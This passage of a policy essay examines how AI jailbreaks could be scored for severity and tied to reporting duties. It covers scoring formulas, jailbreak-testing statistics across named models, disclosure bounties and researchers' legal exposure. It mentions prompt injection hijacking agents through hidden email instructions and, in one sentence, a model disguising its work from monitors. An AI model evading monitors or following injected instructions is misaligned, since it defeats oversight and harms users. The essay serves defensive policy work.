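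### How 0DIN scores jailbreaks

0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, has a more mechanical method. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* explains its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which calculates a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F)

V is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of models it affects. R is the share of test subjects it works on. F, for fidelity, measures how accurate and complete the forbidden answers are.

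0DIN tried a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry on 15 models from seven companies. It worked on nine models from five companies and on two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of about 41%. 0DIN caps the totals at ten models and five companies, so it counted the jailbreak as working on nine of ten models and five of five companies. The score is 10 × (0.25 + 0.135 + 0.198 + 0.123), or 7.06. The caps, which were chosen for administrative convenience, raised it from about 5.9.

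JEF gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, a factor CJS does not measure directly. This helps in deciding whom to warn. But JEF does not measure whether the answer gives anyone a new ability. One of its original test topics is the first chapter of the first Harry Potter book. Another, which applies mainly to Chinese models, is a set of facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. A jailbreak that revealed those facts would defeat a safeguard without helping anyone commit an attack, so a CJS scorer would give it zero.

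### Developers who grade themselves

Developers largely decide how seriously to take a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe AI companies that listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. With a published scale, a company would at least have to say which axis it disputes.

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an obvious reason to score low if a high score leads to bad publicity or a call from the Commerce Department. The easiest way is to give a zero for capability gain, which ends the assessment. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring systems. It would prefer an independent body to run the scale and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, as the most natural choice. The writer is a founding member of OWASP's scoring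 project for AI vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the suggestion, but the concern about self-scoring is fair.

The industry may be moving in the opposite direction. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, possibly by early 2027. Such a body could stop one company from being more lenient than its competitors, but it would be less likely to stop all of them from being lenient together.

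The best argument for letting developers score jailbreaks is that they have most of the evidence. They can read the conversations, test the bypass on unreleased models and see how often users have tried it. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could propose a score and share the tests behind it for a government laboratory to repeat. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, did something similar when it independently verified Anthropic's claim that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber.

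### Whether two scorers would agree

A severity scale is of little use if people applying it in good faith score the same jailbreak differently. Anthropic's draft includes no test of whether they would agree, and in the Fable 5 case the two sides would have put the same bypass at opposite ends of the scale. Even a one-level disagreement is large, because each level is several times as serious as the one below it.

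Judging whether a jailbreak worked at all is simpler than judging its severity, but systems with a single judge still count too many successes. When Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with automated jailbreaks, a panel of three AI judges therefore had to confirm each success by majority vote. Scorers will probably disagree more about how much an answer would help a skilled attacker, because that is harder to judge.

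A formula such as JEF's leaves less room for opinion, since anyone with the same inputs should get the same score. Mistakes are still possible. In the first worked example that 0DIN published, the inputs give a score of 6.93, but 0DIN reports 6.77.

Anthropic and its partners could easily measure agreement by giving twenty past jailbreaks to several teams, including some from governments, and publishing how often the teams chose the same level. The results would also show which axis causes most of the disagreement. If it is capability gain, as seems likely, a fixed set of comparison tools and test tasks would help more than longer definitions.

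### A baseline that moves

When capability gain is measured against existing tools, jailbreak scores can fall even as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a company releases a model that is as good at hacking as Mythos and has hardly any safeguards. Attackers everywhere would be better equipped, but any jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a rival's model would now score zero.

CJS measures how much danger one jailbreak adds to what already exists. That is useful to a government deciding whether to take a particular model off the market, because removing it would achieve little if attackers could switch to another. A government that wants to know how worried to be overall needs a different measure.

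The draft should also limit which tools can count towards the baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with its own Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. If this is always allowed, a developer with two models that share a weakness could excuse it in each by pointing to the other. A stricter rule would count only tools that the developer can't withdraw or repair. The draft should also specify whether a rival's model counts if it has to be jailbroken first. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so counting jailbroken rivals would push many scores towards zero.

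### Severity and likelihood

CJS combines how bad an attack would be with how likely it is, though security experts often keep the two separate. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, and another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6. The first is dangerous but little known, so the developer should fix it quickly and quietly, while the second is common but less harmful and calls for monitoring. A government that saw only the total could not tell them apart, so developers should report the four scores along with the level.

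Even with all four scores, the scale doesn't predict whether anyone will use a jailbreak. Software security has a separate tool for that, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS would require. An equivalent for jailbreaks would need records of which techniques attackers use, and the developers hold most of those records.

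Other measurements show how easily a model's safeguards fail, without rating any particular jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts at 1.4% would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the research group that Gleave leads, compares how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably.

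### Biological and chemical jailbreaks

The CJS scale would need major changes to score jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. It gives its highest capability-gain score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, and gives less weight to help for novices. In biology, help for novices may be the greater danger, because relatively few people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen and a jailbroken model could increase that number.

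Weaponization also differs between cyberattacks and biological attacks. A hacker can run a model's code within minutes and ask for corrections if it fails, but someone with instructions for growing a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice. A biological scale would have to account for those obstacles, whereas the CJS weaponization axis mostly measures how much prompting the attacker has to do.

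Adding up the scores could also understate the worst cases. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. CJS gives fewer points to techniques that are harder to find, so a jailbreak that could contribute to an epidemic might get the same total as a much milder one that is easy to find. A biological scale could avoid this by assigning a minimum level to any jailbreak with a very high capability gain, whatever its scores on the other axes.

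The effects of publicity also differ. Defenders could scan for the Log4Shell vulnerability and fix it once it was public, but publishing instructions for making a pathogen doesn't protect anyone from the disease.

*JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN has extended its scoring with modules for chemical and biological threats. Each module rates a model's answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. These ratings could help a developer compare two versions of a safeguard, but they are a poor guide to danger. A complete set of instructions would get a high rating even if only trained chemists could follow them and those chemists already knew the process.

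## How a severity score could become a legal duty

No law in force in December 2026 bases a company's duty to report a jailbreak on a severity score. Anthropic offered its draft CJS scale as a consistent way for developers and governments to discuss risk, not as a legal test.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main newer proposals in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison covers safety standards, licences and outside verifiers, but not a severity scale for jailbreaks. In an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, three of the four reporting triggers required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

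A narrower bill would more clearly allow regulators to use a severity score. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, so it could base one on a jailbreak score. Reports would also have to describe any safeguard failures, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

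### Four uses for a score

The simplest use of a severity score is as a reporting threshold. A law could require a report on every jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above, even if nobody had used it. European banks already report computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets numerical thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list some of them: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000. A bank can check these figures against its own records. An AI company would find it harder to prove how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

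A severity score could also set the reporting deadline, with less time for higher levels. CISA took this approach to repairs in 2019, when it gave federal agencies 15 days to fix flaws with a critical CVSS score and 30 days to fix those with a high one. Two years later it switched to a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, because attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. Reporting deadlines based on severity alone might similarly lead companies to prioritize the wrong cases.

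Even without a new law, a severity score can become evidence of what a company knew. In New York and Illinois, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred. Suppose police tell a developer on Monday that an unsupervised AI agent has done $1.2 billion of damage, and on Tuesday its staff rate the jailbreak behind the attack CJS-4. If the company waits two weeks to report the incident and then says it hadn't understood its model's role, the attorney general can point to Tuesday's score. Lawyers might advise staff not to write scores down, so a law that relies on scores should make scoring compulsory.

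Finally, a company could use a low score as a defence for not reporting a jailbreak. A law might presume that the company acted reasonably if it applied the scale honestly and kept its test results, and leave the regulator to prove otherwise. This defence would make sense only for jailbreaks that haven't hurt anyone. If a jailbreak leads to someone's death, the EU's definition of a serious incident applies whatever the score.

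### Room in the existing laws

California's exclusion for publicly accessible information already works much like capability gain, because both depend on what the model gave an attacker that wasn't available elsewhere. A developer could use many of the same comparisons for both. But California doesn't count other AI models as public sources, so a company could honestly rate a jailbreak CJS-0 and still be unable to use the exclusion.

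Regulators also need a way to measure "materially increased catastrophic risk", the state laws' test for reporting a model that deceives its developer. A CJS score can't do this directly because it measures what a user gains from a jailbreak, not how well a model hides from its monitors. But a regulator could use the same method of comparing results with a baseline. If the monitors normally catch 95 of 100 simulated attacks but only 40 when the model disguises its work, the risk has increased. The regulator would still have to decide how large a difference is material and whether the attacks could cause a catastrophe.

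The powers to adopt such a measure vary:

- **California.** The text reproduced by CounselStack asks for the reasons an incident qualifies, and a company could give a score there. Cal OES could also use scores to sort reports. But a new box on a form can't make a harmless jailbreak reportable, and the state's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover critical safety incidents.
- **New York.** Because the state's new office can write rules, it has the best chance of adopting a score without going back to the legislature.
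- **European Union.** The Commission can explain in guidelines how it interprets a serious incident, but those guidelines don't bind courts. It can amend some parts of the AI Act by itself, such as the thresholds for systemic risk, but not this definition. Revising the code of practice would be easier, but would affect only developers that sign it.

Companies could also bind themselves now by promising, in the safety frameworks they publish in California, to report CJS-3 jailbreaks, or by listing these jailbreaks among the conditions in their EU model reports.

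### The Cyber Resilience Act's middle course

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability in its product when it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it, even if no harm has occurred yet. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found in good-faith testing should not need a report.

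After becoming aware of the exploitation, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties began on September 11, 2026, and also cover products already on sale by then. Most of the Act's other requirements start on December 11, 2027.

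The Act may already apply to a few jailbreaks. It covers software products, including the remote computing they need to work, but generally not services that exist only online. It could therefore cover a coding agent installed on an engineer's laptop, but probably not a chatbot on a website. Whether it applies also depends on the kind of attack. Someone who takes over a hospital's AI agent by hiding instructions in an email has exploited a weakness in the hospital's system without permission. The Act fits poorly when someone jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account to write malware, because the break-in happens later, on another system and through another flaw.

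An AI law could copy the trigger without those limits. In the earlier pathogen example, the developer found the misuse on day 6, but the AI Office would learn of it only by about day 37. A rule like the Cyber Resilience Act's would require a warning by day 7, early enough for officials to alert laboratories that might sell materials to the customer.

A law that requires a report only after attackers have used a jailbreak depends on developers searching their records for misuse. Waiting is also risky when the jailbreak could help start an epidemic. A sensible law would require developers to report the worst jailbreaks as soon as they confirm them, and milder ones only after attackers have used them.

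### Questions instead of a total

Gomez and colleagues show how a reporting scheme could handle cases that a single score might miss. Their framework decides whether an incident needs an international response by asking eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
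4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, an incident generally needs both severe harm and a cross-border element to escalate. Less serious cases can lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help, and the scheme discards the rest.

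The researchers tested the framework on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. A Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage was escalated immediately. The framework discarded the alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because the model hadn't caused the attack. Discarding that case shows a gap in a scheme meant to get warnings to governments, since the company may have had the kind of information officials needed.

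The fourth question mattered most in cases with many small harms. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok model made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but the framework grouped them and escalated the case. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the case didn't reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so someone following those descriptions strictly might have reached a different result.

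Ten incidents assessed by the scheme's own designers are weak evidence that it would work for a regulator. But two of its features would improve a law based on CJS. Help with weapons of mass destruction should trigger a report without scoring, particularly since CJS covers only hacking. Companies should also assess related jailbreaks together, because fifty minor bypasses with one cause may reveal a serious weakness.

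### Levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, would have federal agencies write the scale. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each. The proposal models these levels on the government's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

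These levels would describe the danger of a model, while CJS describes the danger of one jailbreak. In June, the government was mostly worried about the model's danger, and Anthropic was arguing about the jailbreak's. A law could consider both. It might require a company to report even a low-scoring jailbreak of a model at the highest hazard level if the jailbreak defeats a main safeguard, but exempt the same jailbreak of a homework tutor built on a weak model.

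The proposal would also place federal examiners inside companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. Severity scores would matter less as triggers for reporting, because examiners could see jailbreak records without waiting for a report. But they would still need a way to decide which of hundreds of records to read first.

Six months is ambitious for so many agencies, especially when the capabilities they are measuring change quickly. The alternative is to let companies write the scale. They could do it faster, but they have an obvious interest in the result, because Anthropic and its partners would be drafting a rule that decides when they must report their own failures.

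Governments have turned private standards into public law. American listed companies, for example, follow accounting rules from a private board that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. A jailbreak scale would need similar supervision, and the law should refer to a dated edition. If the duty followed the latest version, the companies that publish the scale could change the law by revising it. US federal regulations already avoid this problem, because when one adopts an outside document, later editions don't automatically apply.

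Some approaches fall between the two. Moran's bill would leave the thresholds to Commerce but require it to consult the industry. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a separate bill under which NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and support common definitions. If that work produced a severity scale, a state regulator could adopt it instead of one written by the companies it regulates.

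### One rule worked through

Suppose New York's office required developers to report jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or higher within 72 hours and list CJS-2 jailbreaks in a quarterly summary. The office would also have to say when the 72 hours start. If they started only when staff agreed on a score, a company could delay its report by arguing about the score. Suppose the office therefore gave developers five days to score a credible finding. The 72 hours would start when they rated it CJS-3 or higher, or at the end of the fifth day if they hadn't rated it.

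In a hypothetical case, a researcher sends a developer a jailbreak that gets the developer's model to find serious flaws in hospital booking software. The assumed scores are as follows.

| Day | What happens | Level | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer receives the finding | Not scored | A score within five days |
| 4 | Staff confirm it, but it works on only one program and takes many attempts | CJS-2 | An entry in the next quarterly summary |
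| 20 | Engineers find that it also works on banking and payroll software | CJS-3 | A report by day 23 |
| 22 | A rival releases a model that finds the same flaws without a jailbreak | CJS-0 if scored again | Still a report by day 23 |

The change on day 20 shows why the developer can't score a jailbreak only once. The rule should require a new score when the technique works on a new kind of target, when somebody publishes it, or when the developer finds misuse. Otherwise, a developer could keep relying on a score it gave before it knew how dangerous the jailbreak was. Each rise to CJS-3 should start a new 72-hour period.

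The drop on day 22 is harder. Anthropic's draft doesn't let a scorer go below the initial score, but in its Log4Shell example, a later assessment gives a lower level because other tools have caught up. The draft doesn't explain how to reconcile the two when someone rescores the same jailbreak. For a legal duty, the highest level reached before the deadline should count. The developer can mention the rival's model in its report, and the office can decide that the case is no longer urgent.

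Companies would also be tempted to score a jailbreak CJS-2 instead of CJS-3, because one point on one axis could decide whether it needs an urgent report or only a line in a quarterly list. The office could look for suspicious patterns. If one company lists 40 CJS-2 jailbreaks in a year and no CJS-3s, while a rival with a similar model lists 25 CJS-2s and 10 CJS-3s, the office should ask for the test results and score a sample itself. It should punish companies only for scores that no reasonable tester could defend.

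Companies would have more reason to choose low scores if a high one could get their model suspended. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). These protections would make it safer for a company to report a CJS-4 honestly than it would have been in June.

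The office could still receive too many reports. Researchers have found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in some leading models. If six developers each had 100 jailbreaks a year at CJS-3 or above, the office would get about 12 urgent reports a week. DORA requires banks to combine incidents with the same root cause, and the office could do the same for jailbreaks. If each report covered ten variants of one trick, the office would get a little more than one a week. A company might abuse this rule by combining unrelated jailbreaks, so each report should explain what the variants have in common.

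Even this improved rule would have made little difference in the Fable 5 case. If Anthropic had rated the bypass CJS-0, it wouldn't have owed a report or a quarterly entry, and officials would still have heard about it from Amazon. If Anthropic had rated it CJS-3, the earliest deadline would have been June 12, three days after the model's release and the day the government restricted it. A shared scale might have helped afterward, because officials could have said which of Anthropic's four scores they disputed and asked for a test to settle the disagreement.

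## Jailbreaks found by outside researchers

A company can't report a jailbreak it doesn't know about. It knows at once when its own red team finds one, but an outside researcher who finds one decides who hears about it first.

Suppose a graduate student finds a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin. If she tells the developer, it may have to update its EU model report or keep a promise to notify the US government, like the one Anthropic made. If she tells the government, the developer loses control of when officials hear about the jailbreak and how serious it sounds, as Anthropic did with Amazon's report. If she posts it on social media, attackers learn of it at the same time as everyone else. If she tells nobody, no deadline starts and the flaw stays unfixed. She could also sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that researchers without a legitimate,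 well-paid channel may turn to the black market.

An outside researcher's message telling a developer about a jailbreak wouldn't trigger a reporting deadline in California, New York or Illinois if nobody has been hurt, but it could matter a great deal later. Suppose she writes on March 1, and on April 10 someone uses the same technique to make a toxin that leaves 60 people seriously ill. If police tell the developer on April 12, its report to New York is probably due by April 15. The March message doesn't change that deadline, but it shows that the developer had almost six weeks to fix the flaw. Victims could use it in a lawsuit, and the EU's AI Office could ask why the developer hadn't updated its model report in March.

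### How easily outsiders find them

In July 2026, Gleave's group, FAR.AI, tested how hard it was to jailbreak the main models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

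The team tried every jailbreak on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Jailbreaks that did well on a few requests went on to a larger set. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in any one area. The term usually implies a broader reach, but under this definition a jailbreak that worked only on cyber requests could qualify.

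| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs are statistical minimums because the team never broke those models. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower figure, $24, for hacking help from Grok.

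The counts are probably higher than the number of separate flaws. The expert relied on a small set of effective building blocks, so many of the 385 Grok jailbreaks must overlap.

Other limits make the results look too reassuring. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards. Its automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found in a sample, but wrongly counted only about 2% of the failures as successes. The two models that held can still be broken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

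Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker, so their results can't be used to score capability gain on the CJS scale or to show that any of these jailbreaks would count as severe.

FAR.AI has worked for OpenAI, whose model did well, so the ranking should be read with some caution. FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted report before publication and sent the affected ones full transcripts of the jailbroken answers. After that, Google and xAI could hardly claim not to know about the weaknesses. FAR.AI also tests released models for governments and the AI Office, so a regulator can sometimes learn of a jailbreak from a tester it hired.

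### Where a researcher can report one

Most researchers don't have FAR.AI's contacts. What they can do depends on the company and on the kind of harm.

| Company and subject | Channel | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking help from Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
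| OpenAI, biological weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback tools inside its products | Excluded from its bounty |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Excluded from its disclosure programme |
| xAI | Email address for safety problems | Excluded from its bounty |

Anthropic announced the open programme in July, after the dispute over Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise these terms but suspect that Anthropic offers them for jailbreaks related to hacking, and not for those related to biological weapons, because the government had just suspended its model over hacking.

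Anthropic accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email. Under the May 2026 rules for its general bug bounty, it pays no rewards for jailbreaks but asks people to send enough detail to reproduce them. An older policy gives a different email address for the same purpose, so researchers might be unsure which one to use.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary biological bounty permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The company's public Safety Bug Bounty is much broader but excludes jailbreaks. When announcing it in March, OpenAI (2026) said it might make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

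The public programme does cover hidden instructions that take over somebody else's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bounty similarly covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without approval. A researcher might earn a reward for finding that an attacker could take over a hospital's AI agent with instructions hidden in an email, but probably not for showing that a user could get help with a weapon from Google's chatbot.

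xAI also separates the two. Its bounty pays up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw, while jailbreak reports go to a safety team's inbox. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots, with redactions, of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response.

It is unclear what xAI "knew" after that, because the automated response shows that the message arrived but not that anyone read it. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company knows what people send to the address it advertises for such reports, since otherwise it could avoid learning about jailbreaks by not checking its inbox.

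### Secrecy and self-grading

A researcher who joins a closed bounty is more likely to get an answer but gives up much of her freedom to discuss her findings. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the terms for an earlier round of its biological bounty that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's closed programme bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without its consent. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on a rival's model may not know whether she can warn the rival.

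Some secrecy makes sense because someone could use a published jailbreak for biological weapons before the developer has fixed it. That reason weakens after the fix. Software companies traditionally asked researchers to stay silent for a few months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that indefinite silence mostly protects a company's reputation.

The companies also grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A researcher may disagree with a low grade, but under the agreement she can't show anyone else the evidence.

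The companies' published positions answer part of this criticism. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That may explain why Google doesn't pay for each jailbreak, but not why researchers have no good way to describe a dangerous technique to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools and found that these collect complaints about particular answers and provide no acknowledgement or way to track a complaint. In its general policies, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, which is hard to reconcile with the terms of its closed bounty.

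Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warn that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", but they don't show that any company ignored a report for this reason. An overworked safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

### Whether an agreement can stop a report to a regulator

A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement has the most legal protection when she reports a breach of the law. American courts generally won't enforce a contract that requires someone to conceal a crime. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects people from trade secret claims if they confidentially tell an official about a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't clearly protect them from breach of contract claims.

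A jailbreak that has hurt nobody usually isn't a violation, because no state law requires the developer to report it. A researcher who just thinks officials should know about it would have to persuade a court that the public interest outweighs her promise not to disclose it. California's whistleblower protection wouldn't help her, since it covers only certain employees. She could use the state's public reporting portal, but that wouldn't release her from her promise.

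European law could protect a researcher better. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, and a company can't remove that protection by contract. A researcher would have reasonable grounds to report a breach if she proved to a developer that its classifiers don't work and, months later, the developer was still assuring the AI Office that they do. If the developer is already fixing the classifiers and correcting its model report, there may be no breach to report. It is also unclear whether entering a bounty in one's spare time counts as work under the directive.

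The full agreements may contain exceptions for governments that the companies' short public descriptions leave out. But a student who can't afford a lawyer may stay quiet even if a court would side with her.

A researcher's confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent a regulator from asking the developer about a jailbreak. The developer has the submission, its date and the grade the developer gave it. The AI Office can demand these records, but it has to suspect that they exist, and the researcher who signed the agreement is the person best placed to tell it.

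### Testing that breaks the terms of use

A researcher can get into legal trouble before she reports anything, because trying to get dangerous answers out of a model usually violates the company's terms of use. The company could close her account or, less plausibly, sue her.

Security researchers often rely on a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) includes one, but it covers only research done under the policy, and the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic also welcomes jailbreak reports by email in the same policy. It would be unlikely to sue someone who sent one, but the policy doesn't clearly promise that it won't.

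The promise also has limits for the people it covers. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it promises only not to take legal action, so it could still close her account. Researchers also must not tell any "third party" about a flaw until Anthropic gives notice. Read literally, "third party" includes a government, so a researcher who warned officials first might lose her protection.

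Criminal charges are less likely. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that law narrowly, which makes it harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as hacking. But neither the policy nor the ruling addresses jailbreaks, and prosecutors could dispute whether a chatbot answering a request it should refuse counts as a "security flaw".

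Stanford CRFM proposed in 2025 that AI companies promise to protect responsible researchers and that researchers follow a checklist for good-faith testing. The simplest version would extend existing safe harbours to jailbreaks and state that researchers keep the protection if they tell a regulator about a jailbreak.

### Creating a record that the company knew

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected companies. Participants would still keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. If a researcher reported a jailbreak to the developer on June 1 and used the exception to send the same report to a regulator on June 3, the regulator would have a dated copy that the developer couldn't lose. But the regulator would get that copy only if she took the trouble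 to send it and knew which office to contact.

They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, senior managers would have to sign off on the decision, which would leave evidence that they knew about the jailbreak.

Their longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive jailbreaks all year, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government offices at the same time. If a jailbreak of one company's model also worked on a rival's, the rival couldn't claim to have heard about it months later, because both would have the same date of notice. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to fix its models, so it would have to record when it notified them.

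The clearinghouse would give governments more information about harmless jailbreaks than the current statutes do, but only if companies and researchers took part. The participating companies would also fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would need protection from pressure to grade leniently. Its collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be very attractive to thieves.

A more modest tool, FLARE-AI, already exists. It is an open-source reporting form from a group of universities and other organisations, and it was running as a demonstration in July, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and the number of fields on a form ranged from 7 to 53. Many AI researchers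 didn't know which channels existed.

People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first state whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, they fill in at least six fields and get a standard report that software can read. They can keep the report or send it to AI companies, incident databases and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the recipient can then fix the flaw or coordinate disclosure among the affected companies.

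Whether an incident law applies depends largely on the answer to the question about harm, but FLARE-AI accepts the report either way. FLARE-AI doesn't replace a company's own legal report, because Longpre and colleagues did not design it to produce filings for regulators such as the AI Office.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. This protects them from theft, but it means that the dated record exists only where the researcher sends it. If she downloads the report and sends it to nobody, a company could dispute the file's date. If she sends it only to the developer, the developer has the record and she may have trouble proving that anyone read it. The safest choice is to send it to the developer and the CERT Coordination Center on the same day. The Center would then have an independent copy and could contact the developer itself if nobody replied.

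## How reporting duties affect companies' own red-teaming

A developer can look for jailbreaks more thoroughly than any outsider because its staff can test a model before release, switch safeguards on and off, and read every answer. Reporting duties could give the company a reason to look less hard. If a duty starts only when a company learns of a jailbreak, the company may prefer not to find out when reporting is burdensome enough.

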